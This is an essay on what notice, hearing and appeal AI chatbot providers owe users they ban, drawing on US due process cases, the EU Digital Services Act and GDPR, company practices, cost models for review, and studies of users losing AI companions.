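### Whether a company owes process without a legal duty

Four years after Jackson lost, the Supreme Court ruled for a family in Memphis whose utility had repeatedly cut them off over a disputed bill. The city owned the Memphis utility, so the Constitution applied. Ownership determines whether a customer has a constitutional claim, but it has little bearing on how the company ought to treat her, because losing power does her the same harm either way.

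A provider that encourages users to keep years of work in its product is in a similar position to the hospital in one of the California cases. The hospital had invited a family doctor to train as a surgeon, and he closed his practice and moved his family to accept, though users have usually given up much less. It dismissed him a year and a half later without a hearing. The court reasoned that a person who already has an important benefit may deserve protections that a new applicant does not, which is also why doctors owe more to patients than to strangers.

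The provider also has far more power over a dispute than the user, because it writes the rules, runs the detector, keeps the logs and decides the appeal. Even a conscientious company can make mistakes if it investigates without hearing from the user. In one of the orthodontists' cases, the associations investigated a dentist's practice and rejected him because he shared patients with a less qualified partner. The trial court thought the investigation was enough, but the state's highest court disagreed because nobody had given him a chance to answer the charge.

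People also value the chance to respond for its own sake. Yeazell (1986), in *Fair Hearing*, notes that the right to know why and to respond has spread to many settings where the Constitution does not require it. *Fair Hearing in Historical Perspective* (1979), a law review article, describes a common wish to get past the computer and receive "a sensible human response". Someone who did break a rule may share that wish, and her explanation may justify a lighter penalty even if it does not clear her.

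The most obvious objection is freedom of contract, since the user agreed to the terms. Brown made the same point about Dr. Potvin. But a provider that is free to choose its rules can still be wrong about who broke them. The majority in *Potvin* left insurers free to set their own standards for removing doctors. A provider could likewise ban all sexual role play without a hearing on whether the rule is wise. But whether a particular user engaged in it is a question of fact, and the user may have evidence the provider lacks.

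Brown also expected insurers to lose business if they dropped doctors their patients wanted. Competition gives AI providers a reason to treat customers well, and it reduces the harm to a banned user who can switch. It is less effective at preventing wrongful bans, because customers cannot compare how often each company bans people wrongly. Switching also doesn't recover a diary that the first provider has kept.

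Cost is a stronger objection. Anthropic issued 11.4 million bans in half a year, too many to hold anything like a trial for each. In his dissent in the Supreme Court's 1970 case on welfare payments, Justice Hugo Black warned that if officials could not easily remove people from the rolls, they would investigate applicants exhaustively before admitting them, leaving needy people without aid in the meantime. AI providers could likewise demand a passport and a payment history from every new user. Having to send a clear email and conduct a short human review probably wouldn't lead them to do this, but having to allow lawyers and witnesses might.

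Process can also help people who misuse the service. A fraudster who learns which payment pattern led to his detection will change it, and he will appeal if he can keep working in the meantime. The provider can avoid much of this by describing the conduct without revealing how it was detected. A notice such as "You used this account to write messages impersonating a bank" lets an innocent user respond while telling a guilty one little he didn't know. The provider can also keep the account suspended during the appeal, which removes most of the reward for filing a false one.

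These objections justify limiting the process a provider offers, but not refusing to offer any. A company that accuses someone of misconduct should normally tell her what it thinks she did wrong and let her respond. The objections are much stronger when there is no person to hear from, as when one program opens ten thousand fake accounts overnight.

### What a hearing contains

In the welfare case, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City required caseworkers who doubted that someone still qualified for benefits to discuss it with them first. If a supervisor agreed with the caseworker, the city sent a letter with its reasons and gave the person seven days to ask a higher official, in writing, to reconsider. The person could get a full hearing only after the payments had stopped.

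The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was too late, because an eligible person might have nothing to live on while waiting. Before ending benefits, the city had to let recipients speak to the decision-maker in person, question hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer. The decision-maker had to be impartial, rely only on the rules and the evidence at the hearing, and give reasons. An official who had helped make the original decision could not review it. But the court did not require a full trial or a long written opinion.

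The justices thought written replies inadequate partly because many welfare recipients lacked the education to write effectively. This is less of a problem for chatbot users, who use the service mostly by writing. The justices also objected that a written statement cannot adapt to whatever the official finds important. An appeal form that accepts one message and returns a verdict has the same problem. If a reviewer could write back to ask the security teacher why she wanted to understand the malware, the teacher would get much of the benefit of an oral hearing without anyone having to arrange one.

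The Memphis case concerned a much smaller sum. Willie and Mary Craft had bought a house that had once been a duplex and still had two sets of gas and electricity meters. The city's utility sent them two bills a month, one to "Willie S. Craft" and the other to "Willie C. Craft", and cut them off five times for non-payment. Mary Craft missed work to visit the utility's offices, where nobody gave her a satisfactory explanation. A trial judge eventually recommended a credit of $35.

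In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the majority held that the utility's "final notice" was defective because it told customers to pay or lose service without telling them how to dispute the bill, including "where, during which hours of the day, and before whom". Before the cut-off, customers were entitled to meet an employee with the power to correct a mistake. The court rejected the utility's argument that customers could sue instead, because the sums were usually too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

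The majority had a good answer to Justice John Paul Stevens's objection, in dissent, that a homeowner hardly needs instructions on how to complain about a bill. The utility had handled 33,000 complaints about high bills in 1973 without ever sending customers a description of the process, and Mary Craft had tried repeatedly to find it. After the ruling, Frierson Graves, who had argued for the utility, published its new notices and procedures in *Termination Procedures and the Due Process Clause* (1980) as guidance for other cities.

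OpenAI's ban emails of June 2026 offered an appeal without naming the offence. A user needs to know what they are accused of and how to contest it, and a provider can put both in the same email.

The Supreme Court often says that due process requires "some kind of hearing", without saying what kind. In *Some Kind of Hearing* (1975), the federal appeals judge Henry Friendly tried to make the phrase more precise by listing the possible elements of a hearing. Ballotpedia's summary of his list includes the nine below, most of which have a workable equivalent for an AI ban.

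| Element of a hearing | Equivalent for an AI ban |
|---|---|
| An unbiased tribunal | A reviewer who did not make the first decision and gains nothing by upholding it |
| Notice of the action and its grounds | An email that names the rule, the conduct and the date |
| A chance to argue against the action | A reply that a person reads before the ban becomes final |
| The right to present evidence and call witnesses | A way to attach documents, such as a course outline or an employer's letter |
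| The right to know the opposing evidence | The flagged passages, unless showing them would endanger someone |
| Cross-examination of hostile witnesses | Seldom useful, since the evidence is mostly the user's own text, but a reviewer can put questions to someone who complained |
| A decision based only on the evidence presented | No new accusation that the user has not had a chance to answer |
| Representation by a lawyer | Permission for a lawyer, relative or colleague to write for the user |
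| A record of the evidence | A saved file that a later reviewer can check |

A provider would waste money if it offered all nine to someone who lost a free account for sending spam. But if a user faces a permanent ban and a report to the police, the provider would find it hard to defend leaving out any of them, even the lawyer.

### The balance in Mathews v. Eldridge

In 1976 the Supreme Court adopted a general method for deciding which safeguards are worth having. The government had stopped paying disability benefits to George Eldridge, who suffered from chronic anxiety and back strain, according to Annenberg Classroom. He wanted a hearing before the payments ended, of the kind *Goldberg* required. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), which reproduces the judgment, lists three factors. The first two are what the person stands to lose and the risk that the existing procedure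 will take it from them by mistake, including how much an added safeguard would reduce that risk. The court weighs these against the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

Eldridge lost because disability benefits were not based on financial need, so a mistake would usually do less harm than it would to someone on welfare, and because decisions rested mainly on doctors' routine reports, which a live hearing would do little to improve. Still, before his payments stopped, he received a letter with reasons and could read the evidence and reply in writing. The customers OpenAI suspended in June 2026 apparently got none of this before losing access.

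Two years later the court applied the same balance in *Memphis Light*, and the customers won. Losing heat or water can endanger health, and the utility relied on computers that made billing mistakes. The court cited New York figures showing that customers won 16% of the complaints that regulators investigated. Anthropic's overturn rate for ban appeals, 10.6% in early 2026, is not far below that, although appealing a ban differs from disputing a bill.

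To apply the balance, suppose a provider has flagged 10,000 accounts for a ban, and 300 of them belong to innocent people. Human review costs $10 per account, or $100,000 in all, and catches 80% of the mistakes. It would therefore prevent 240 wrongful bans at about $417 each. The review is worthwhile if a wrongful ban costs the user more than that on average.

More generally, if *c* is the cost of one review, *e* the share of flags that are wrong and *k* the share of mistakes that reviewers catch, the review pays when the user's loss is greater than *c* / (*ek*). If half of the flags were wrong, this threshold would fall to $25. If only 0.4% were wrong, which is the lowest estimate for Anthropic's bans in early 2026, it would rise to $3,125.

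Appeals cost less per mistake corrected because innocent people are more likely than guilty ones to file them. If each appeal costs $10, each reversal costs about $95 at Anthropic's overturn rate in early 2026.

Reviewers can also mistakenly clear people who are dangerous. If they cleared 1% of the 9,700 violators in the example, and each of those 97 people then did $500 of damage, the threshold would rise from $417 to about $619.

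### When to suspend first and hold the hearing later

The calculation so far leaves out the harm violators do while they wait for a decision. Suppose each does $5 of harm a day if the account stays open, and a review takes three days. A suspension costs an innocent user $20 a day, and a permanent wrongful ban costs her $1,000. In the last row of the table, only users who appeal get a review, and 60% of the innocent users and 3% of the violators appeal.

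| Procedure | Cost of reviews | Harm by violators during review | Loss to innocent users | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ban at once, with no review | $0 | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Review every case, then ban | $100,000 | $145,500 | $60,000 | $305,500 |
| Suspend, then review every case | $100,000 | $0 | $74,400 | $174,400 |
| Suspend, then review appeals only | $4,710 | $0 | $164,640 | $169,350 |

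Reviewing every case before acting is slightly worse than having no review, because 9,700 violators stay active for three more days. Suspending accounts first and reviewing them afterward prevents that harm, and the 240 innocent users who get their accounts back lose only $60 each.

The length of the review doesn't affect whether to suspend first, because both kinds of harm grow every day. In this example, suspending first is better if the average violator would do more than about 49 cents of harm a day. If the flags were less reliable and half the 10,000 flagged users were innocent, suspending first would be better only if the average violator would do more than $16 of harm a day. A provider with only weak evidence that someone is sharing a login should therefore leave the account open while it asks them about it.

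Even a good procedure can be worse than none if the review is slow. If the review took thirty days, suspending first and reviewing every case would cost $304,000, slightly more than banning everyone without review. The provider can usually speed up the review, so this is not a reason to skip it.

Reviewing only appeals is slightly cheaper than the other options in the table, but it leaves 156 innocent people banned, compared with 60 if the provider reviews every case. Reviewing every case is better if a wrongful ban costs more than about $1,050. Reviewing only appeals also works only if innocent people file them. If a vague email led just 20% of them to appeal, the total cost would rise from $169,350 to about $258,000. A clearer email would prevent almost $90,000 of loss, and the extra reviews would cost the provider only $1,200. This is a good argument for the kind of notice that Memphis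 had to give its utility customers.

### What the balance can miss

The *Mathews* test treats a hearing mainly as a way to prevent mistakes. Under it, a provider with a perfect detector would owe a banned user no explanation. Many people would still think it wrong to end years of someone's work with a form email, even if she had broken the rule. The judgment repeats Justice Felix Frankfurter's remark that the right to be heard before suffering grievous loss is "a principle basic to our society", but the three factors give that principle little weight apart from its effect on accuracy.

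Dignity is a better argument for some safeguards than for others. Telling a user what she did and reading her reply shows her respect and takes very little effort. Cross-examination would add little, and an automated reply that pretends to come from a person might add to the insult. Dignity gives providers no reason to hold hearings for a network of fake accounts, because bots have no dignity to protect.

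A low average loss can obscure large losses to a few people. Suppose 297 of the 300 innocent users would lose only $20 each, while the other three would lose $30,000 each because their accounts hold business records. The average loss is about $320, which is below the $417 needed to justify reviewing all 10,000 accounts. The provider could still find those three people by first reviewing old accounts with a lot of stored work. Money is also a poor measure of some losses, such as a diary. A provider that counted only financial losses would give the diary's author less weight than someone who missed a small invoice.

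The most serious weakness is that the provider would weigh its own costs against the user's loss, while in *Mathews* judges who did not work for the agency weighed its costs against Eldridge's loss. The provider pays for the review, but the user gets most of the benefit. A customer on a $20 monthly plan brings in $240 a year, so a company that thought only of its own revenue would not spend $417 to avoid losing her by mistake. It would spend that on a customer who pays $200 a month. The users who pay the most would then get the most careful hearings, whereas in *Goldberg* the court gave its fullest protection to welfare recipients.

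The provider also supplies the numbers used to judge whether a review is worthwhile. It can make one look pointless by assuming that its detector is rarely wrong or that banned users can easily go elsewhere. An outside auditor could check how often the detector is wrong by examining a random sample of bans. Users would have to supply much of the evidence on how easily they can switch, and the provider will learn how a ban harmed them only if it asks.

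## Notice and appeal in law and in company practice

A banned user in the EU may have legal rights that a user in the United States lacks. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, covers how online services treat people whose posts they remove or whose accounts they close. But its strongest protections apply to services that publish what users write, so they may not cover most chatbot conversations, which are private.

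### What the Digital Services Act requires

Duties under the Act depend on the type of service. Every "intermediary service", a broad category that includes search engines, must describe its moderation methods in its terms and enforce its rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner". Hosting services, which store information at a user's request, have further duties, and online platforms, which also make that information available to the public, have more.

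Article 17 requires a hosting service that closes an account because of something the user provided to give the user a statement of reasons no later than the day the ban starts. The service must name the rule, set out the facts it relied on, explain why the user's material broke the rule, and say whether it used automated tools. It must also explain how to contest the decision, in enough detail to make a challenge realistic. OpenAI's vague ban emails of June 2026 would fall well short of these requirements.

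The article does not require a service to give a statement to people who send deceptive commercial messages in bulk. It also does not seem to require one for a ban unrelated to what the user wrote or uploaded, such as a ban for logging in from an unsupported country.

Article 20 gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain to the company, free of charge. The platform must reverse a ban if the complaint shows that the user's conduct "does not warrant the measure taken", so a user who broke a rule can still argue that the penalty was too harsh. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, and the platform may not leave it entirely to software.

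Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified. This costs them little or nothing, and the body normally has 90 days to decide. The platform must cooperate in good faith but does not have to follow the decision. Users can go to court at any stage.

Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only for a reasonable period and after a warning. The platform must consider how serious the violations were, what the user intended, if it can tell, and what share of the user's material was illegal. Considering the share protects heavy users, because ten illegal posts weigh less in an account with 50,000 posts than in one with twelve. After a warning, platforms must also temporarily stop handling complaints from people who keep filing baseless ones. An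 AI provider worried about receiving many baseless appeals could adopt the same rule.

Small companies are exempt from Articles 20, 21 and 23. A start-up with twenty employees and a popular companion app could therefore owe its users less than a large social network does, even if they depend on it more.

### How far these duties reach chatbots

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", the first AI chatbot to receive that status (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The label applies to search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include risk assessments and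 independent audits.

The Commission's designation of ChatGPT as a search engine does not give banned users a right of appeal, because Articles 20, 21 and 23 apply to online platforms. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the chat function does not always search the web, and that the Commission has not decided that function's status.

*Between search and platform*, by Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), argues that ChatGPT is also a hosting service, because it stores people's prompts and they expect to be able to return to them. The model, not the user, writes the answers, as other scholars have objected, but bans for misuse usually concern what the user typed, and someone who keeps a diary in ChatGPT is asking OpenAI to store it. If courts agree that ChatGPT is a hosting service, OpenAI will owe European users a statement of reasons when it bans them over a chat. Article 18 will also require it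 to inform the authorities promptly if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

Storing private chats would not make ChatGPT an online platform, since the public can't see them. Lorente and Gardhouse think most custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users can build and publish, do meet the definition. On that view, the duties would apply as follows:

| Duty | Services it binds | Ban over a private chat | Ban over a published GPT |
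|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate enforcement (Article 14) | All intermediary services | Yes | Yes |
| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | Hosting services | Yes | Yes |
| Internal complaint (Article 20) | Online platforms | No | Yes |
| Outside dispute body (Article 21) | Online platforms | No | Yes |
| Warning before suspension for frequent illegal content (Article 23) | Online platforms | No | Yes |

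The difference between the last two columns is hard to defend, because both users lose the same account.

OpenAI may already offer more than this minimum. In its DSA report for 2025, which covers ChatGPT itself as well as search and custom GPTs, OpenAI writes that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. OpenAI does not say which decisions, so a person banned over a private chat cannot tell whether they have a legal right to appeal or whether OpenAI allows it voluntarily.

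Anthropic says that only some features of Claude.ai fall under the Act. Web search appears to be one of them, since the company describes blocking illegal web addresses in search results as part of its compliance. Its report for May to December 2025 covers moderation and complaints only for those features, so it doesn't show how European users fared among the 1.45 million accounts that Anthropic banned worldwide in the second half of that year. Anthropic is unlikely to join ChatGPT in the top tier soon, because it said in late 2025 that its EU user numbers were "well below" the threshold.

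### Decisions made by software

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, may help users of private chats more, because it applies whether or not a service is a platform. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

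Losing a free account used for recipes is probably not significant enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply, but losing a tool that someone needs to earn a living may be. In 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam applied the article to several Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that staff had been involved, but the court found their part in the decisions little more than symbolic. A provider therefore can't avoid the article by having an employee click "confirm" on every ban the software proposes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to give companies more room to automate decisions connected with a contract.

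The GDPR also entitles people to a copy of their personal data, and a ban does not end that right.

The Santa Clara Principles are a voluntary standard that academics and advocacy groups published in 2018 and revised in 2021. They call for companies to publish enforcement numbers, tell each user which rule they broke, and offer an appeal to a person who took no part in the first decision. This last requirement is stricter than the DSA, which does not expressly require a new decision-maker. Google endorsed the 2018 version, although the drafters were thinking mainly of social media posts.

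### What banned users get now

The table compares the companies' help pages, policies and American consumer terms.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | "May" give details and reasons | Help page lists three broad grounds | Promised "when reasonably possible", with exceptions |
| Route of appeal | Link in the ban email, or a web form | Form that opens after logging in to the banned account | Appeal to Google |
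| Human review | Yes, according to its 2024 EU report | Its safeguards team "can further investigate" | Not promised in the general terms |
| Deadline for a reply | None | None | None in the general terms |
| Data export after a ban | Not mentioned on its help page about bans | Self-service, but sometimes limited | Promised when Google closes a service |
| Refund after a breach | None, unless the law requires one | None | No clause in the general terms |

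Anthropic has the best arrangement for data and puts the export tool on the same screen as the appeal form. An export can help with the appeal because the user can reread the conversations that might have caused the ban. But the company limits some exports, so users facing the most serious accusations may have the least material for their appeals.

OpenAI asks users to give their user ID and organisation ID when they appeal, which may be hard to find after losing access. It promises to answer "as promptly as possible". OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* says the company typically responds to problematic content with a warning or a blocked answer, and bans people only for "egregious behavior". A company that reserves bans for such behavior should be able to say what the user did, which makes a vague ban notice harder to excuse.

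Users report worse treatment than the help pages suggest. The post *False Positive Account Deactivation* says that OpenAI's notice had no appeal link, only an instruction to contact the help centre. Another, *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, says that OpenAI rejected an appeal and would accept no more. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether either ban was mistaken, but the second complaint fits what OpenAI staff have said about final decisions.

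No AI Lockout, a student-led campaign, began after Anthropic banned one founder's father, who lived in California and was paying for Claude Max, an expensive subscription. By the family's account, he sent several emails over three or four weeks and never heard from a person. The final reply said only that Anthropic could not reinstate him "due to a violation of our Usage Policy", and neither he nor anyone he asked for help could tell which rule, if any, he had broken.

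The campaign demands clear reasons, real human review, warnings where appropriate, access to data after a ban, and a path back. According to its help page, Anthropic now provides much of the data access, although the family says he had no way to export his conversations. The company may have added the option later or restricted it in his case. The demand for a path back is the most debatable. It suits people who shared a login or misread a rule, but someone who used a chatbot to plan a bombing has no claim to it. A provider could give people in the first group a date on which they may reapply.

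### What happens when outsiders review bans

No outside body has published results for chatbot bans, so the best evidence comes from social media. In the second half of 2025, very large platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million internal complaints they decided, or 39.1%, according to Maynard's *DSA appeals do they work*. The companies reported these figures themselves, and TikTok, Meta and Google handled most of the complaints.

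Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes that users took outside the company. The centre is certified under Article 21 and handles cases about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services. Between April 2025 and March 2026, it overturned 59% of the decisions for which it could examine the disputed content. Many of those cases concerned posts that a platform had refused to remove. In cases about suspended accounts, it overturned 35% of decisions.

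That 35% comes from fewer than 150 cases. The centre had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but in the vast majority the platforms did not hand over the content that had led to the ban. Some said they could not find it, and others sent only the user's profile text. These cases may be unrepresentative in either direction, since platforms may find it easier to produce evidence when their case is strong, and users with a good case may be more likely to complain.

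When a platform sends nothing, the centre can decide in the user's favour by default, as it did in 72% of its decisions. But its decisions do not bind the platforms, and many users who had "won" wrote to the centre in frustration. Decisions took 65 days on average. An outside body for AI bans would need a right to see the evidence, and providers would need to face consequences for missing deadlines.

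Legal duties have not guaranteed good internal appeals either. The accounting firm KPMG compared the audits of very large services under the DSA and found that auditors gave the most negative opinions on compliance with the content moderation rules, with Articles 20 and 23 among the worst.

In 2026, Camille Hanson and her husband, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, lost Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. Meta rejected their appeal after a week and told them they could not request another review, according to *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026). Meta had said that month it would give AI more responsibility for bans and appeals. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals.

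Meta replies that its new moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff. Even if that is right, it supports using AI for first decisions more than for appeals. An appeal is useful when the second reviewer is likely to catch the first one's mistakes, and a similar model reading the same text may well repeat them. A person who makes slightly more errors overall, but different ones, could still correct many of the software's mistakes.

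### A notice the user can answer

Suppose the computer security teacher lives in Lyon, and a provider suspends her account over a conversation about malware. It could write to her:

> We suspended your account on 3 March because we believe you used it to develop malware, which our rules forbid. On 2 March you uploaded a program that steals saved passwords and asked how to hide it from antivirus software. Our software flagged the conversation, and an employee read it before we acted. If you had a legitimate reason, you can reply by 2 April and attach anything that supports it. Someone who did not make this decision will answer within seven days. You can still download your other conversations.

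This takes a minute to read, and she then knows she can send her course outline, or explain that she was at a wedding on 2 March and that a colleague has her password.

The notice does not describe the classifier, its threshold or the words that set it off, and Article 17 does not require that much detail. The provider has to disclose that it used automated tools, but not how someone could evade them. It should reveal who reported a user only where "strictly necessary", which would protect, for example, a woman who had reported her stalker.

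### Evidence the provider keeps secret

Providers can object that detailed reasons help abusers avoid detection, even if a notice describes only the user's conduct. A criminal who has tried forty versions of a request would learn from a precise notice which one the software caught, and could go back to the other thirty-nine. The provider can reduce this risk by giving a range of dates and not quoting the message. It should not withhold all explanation from the user because of this risk.

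Courts have dealt with much more sensitive secrets. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights considered the cases of men Britain had detained as suspected terrorists, partly on secret evidence. Special lawyers could see that evidence but could not discuss it with them. The court held that each man still had to know enough about the allegations to answer them. Someone accused of attending a training camp at a particular place and time can offer an alibi, but a general assertion gives him nothing to rebut. Detention is far worse than losing a chatbot account, so providers don't need special lawyers for every ban, but a banned user also needs specifics to answer an accusation.

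The EU's highest court took a similar approach to commercial secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the system had used their data. If the company claimed that some of this was a trade secret, it had to show the material to the regulator or a court, which would decide how much to disclose.

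Secret evidence matters most when a provider links one account to another, as OpenAI reportedly did with the Pro subscriber who denied ever having a second account. Suppose the link is a device fingerprint, a set of technical details that helps to identify a computer. If the provider disclosed this, a fraudster would know to buy another laptop. The provider could instead disclose part of the earlier account's email address and the month in which the account was open. An innocent user might recognise a flatmate's email address, or point out that she bought her computer second-hand after that date.

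The reviewer should see the fingerprint and try to prove it wrong. She could check how many other accounts share it. If sixty do, and most have nothing else in common, the computer may belong to a university library. She could also look for evidence that does not depend on the fingerprint, such as a shared payment card or the same unusual prompts. If she finds none, and the fingerprint often matches unrelated people, the provider should restore the account. She should record what she checked so that an outside auditor can see whether reviewers test secret evidence.

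### A new reviewer, a deadline and a remedy

The reviewer should have taken no part in the original decision and should not report to the person who made it. It also helps if she reads the evidence and the user's reply before she sees the first reviewer's conclusion, because people tend to agree with a judgement they have already seen. A provider can test its reviewers by mixing in old bans that it knows were mistakes. If they uphold most of those bans, the appeals process is failing to correct errors.

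The DSA requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" way but sets no specific deadline. Google has told users that most reviews of restrictions on Search features take about two business days, according to No AI Lockout, though these cases are simpler than most bans. OpenAI took eleven days to restore log4j's account. A week is a reasonable limit for an ordinary appeal, with a short extension if the reviewer has to ask the user a question. If the provider misses the deadline, it should restore the account until it decides, so that the user doesn't lose access because of the provider's delay, unless the suspected misuse could seriously hurt someone.

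After a successful appeal, the provider should restore the user's plan, files and prepaid credit, and add time to replace the days she lost. It should also delete the violation from her record, or the violation may count against her the next time software flags her work. If the ban had spread to her employer's workspace, the provider should lift that restriction too.

When the provider rejects an appeal, it should answer the user's main argument. For example, it might write, "You sent a course outline, but the program you uploaded was running on computers outside the school." This reason gives an honest user something specific to correct, and the reviewer has to read the outline to write it.

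A justified ban is a weak reason to keep money for a service the user will never receive. The provider may deduct what the misuse cost it, and a fraudster who paid with a stolen card should get nothing, because the money belongs to the card's owner. But someone banned in the second month of an annual subscription has already lost the account. Keeping the fees for the other ten months adds a fine based on her choice of payment plan rather than her misconduct.

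## Protecting users who depend on the service

Notice, reasons and an appeal protect every user against mistakes, but users who depend on the service need more, because even a short or fully justified cut-off can hurt them badly. If a provider mistakenly suspends a blind man who uses a chatbot to read his post, and takes a week to correct it, he may miss a hospital appointment because he couldn't read the letter. A refund does little to make up for that.

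### Four kinds of dependence

| Kind of dependence | Example | What sudden loss does | What helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship | A student who talks to the same character every night | Grief, and the loss of a confidant | Time to say goodbye, and a copy of the history |
| Disability support | A blind man who has a chatbot read his post and medicine labels | Lost independence, and sometimes danger, within hours | Continued access to that one function |
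| Paid work | A translator whose glossaries and half-finished job are in her account | Missed deadlines and lost clients | An immediate export |
| Agents | Software that pays a user's bills and answers his email | Payments and bookings that stop halfway | A list of unfinished tasks, and a way to disconnect the agent |

Companionship is often the least urgent of the four, though it gets most of the attention from researchers and the press. A grieving user suffers for weeks, but a user who relies on the service to read medicine labels may be in danger the same evening. Knox and colleagues cite research on voice assistants as aids for autistic teenagers and for people with limited mobility or multiple sclerosis. These users could switch to a rival product, but they might need someone else to set it up and a long time to get used to it.

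People who depend on a chatbot for work usually need their files more than the chatbot itself. A translator who loses her account can switch to a competitor's model the same day if she still has her glossaries, but otherwise she may have to rebuild years of terminology choices before her next deadline.

A data export isn't enough to protect a user whose agent acts for him through his other accounts. Suppose an agent has booked a man's flight to Madrid and is waiting for hotel prices to fall when the provider bans him. He may not know that the hotel was never booked. The agent may also keep its permission to read his email and spend his money after the ban, when he can no longer log in to see which accounts he connected. The provider should stop the agent, cancel its access to his other accounts, and email him a list of what it had finished, started and scheduled.

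### What studies of lost companions found

The largest study of how these relationships end is *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026). The researchers collected posts from five Reddit forums about AI companions, of which 307,717 still had readable text. They used a language model to pick out 86,551 that might concern an ending, such as a shutdown, a changed model or a user's decision to delete the app. They then read about 800 posts closely, in rounds of about a hundred, until two rounds in a row produced nothing new. This method, called grounded theory, builds an explanation from the material instead of testing one chosen in advance.

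The count of 86,551 is probably much too high. Two of the researchers read 500 random posts and found 50 about endings, which suggests about 31,000 in the whole collection. This matters little for the study's main findings, which come from the posts that people read.

Users reacted very differently to similar events, depending on how they explained them. Many thought of the companion as separate from the company's software. Those who blamed the company for a change tended to believe that the real companion was still there, trapped behind a safety filter, and to keep trying to rescue it. One user repeatedly loaded old conversations into new chats, knowing that the character would "glitch, and die again", and described this as an addiction. Users who thought the loss was final were more likely to look back on the relationship and accept that it was over.

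People who ended the relationship themselves generally found it easier to move on, even when it hurt. One user left after an AI companion had helped her realise that she was transgender and given her the confidence to come out. But these people may already have been readier to leave, so a "delete" button might not have the same effect for everyone else.

The study sorts these reactions into seven patterns and proposes four principles for designing better endings:

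- **Closure:** make it clear that the relationship is ending, and let the user decide when where possible.
- **Restoration:** leave room for grief, but also turn the user's attention to what comes next.
- **Practice:** present role play as a rehearsal for dealing with people, and mark it clearly as fiction.
- **Relatedness:** encourage the user to contact friends and family throughout, so that another chatbot does not simply take the companion's place.

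Nobody has tested whether these principles reduce distress. The last two concern how a company should build a companion, so they come too late for a user who is about to lose one. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also acknowledge that some users have no accepting friends or family to turn to.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines the protest that followed when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Two researchers read all 1,482 English posts on X that used #Keep4o in a nine-day period. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. One user who ran a creative business called losing the model without notice "a huge blow to business".

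Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model made people angrier about their rights. Among posts with complaints about lost choice, 27.7% also used language about rights or consent, compared with 14.9% of the others. The figure was 51.6% for posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", but there were only 31 of these. Complaints about lost choice were not clearly linked to more grief. This suggests that some of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change, and that a provider could avoid that anger by giving notice and keeping the old model available for a while.

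Earlier cases were similar. In February 2023 Replika, a companion app, removed erotic role play, and users described their companions as "lobotomized". Later that year another app, Soulmate, shut down, and some users held digital funerals. Lai reports that the researcher Jaime Banks found that Soulmate's users spoke of the ending as a deletion, a departure or a death. Some tried to recreate their companion on another service, while others thought it could exist only in Soulmate.

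None of this research can show how common serious distress is. People who easily switched to another app had little reason to post, and those in the deepest distress may not have posted either. The #Keep4o posts came from only 381 accounts, all using the slogan of a campaign to bring the model back, and people trying to persuade a company may exaggerate. Researchers also can't use posts to separate the effect of losing a companion from the effect of the loneliness that led someone to use one.

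A provider that has already decided to close a companion service could study how the closure affects users by closing it for randomly chosen groups a few weeks apart and asking willing users in each group about their sleep, mood and contact with other people. If users who had just lost their companions were doing worse than users who still had theirs, the closure would be the likely reason.

### How real services ended

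| Ending | Notice | Taper | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o withdrawn, August 2025 | None for most users | None | To GPT-5; paying users got GPT-4o back within days |
| Character.AI chat for minors, November 2025 | 27 days | Two hours a day at first, then less | To other features, such as stories |
| GPT-4o retired from ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days | None | To newer models |
| Qwen characters, July 2026 | 6 days for humanlike characters, 11 for the rest | None | None |
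| Doubao characters, July 2026 | 12 days | None | Three months to export or move a character to a sister app |

When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, it helped people who missed the model but also taught them that protest could bring one back. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised plenty of notice if it ever withdrew GPT-4o again. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That could still be several hundred thousand people in a service with hundreds of millions of users, and those who had stuck with an old model for six months were probably among the most attached. Two weeks was long enough to save their conversations, but it was hardly plenty of notice for someone who had built a business or a daily routine around the model.

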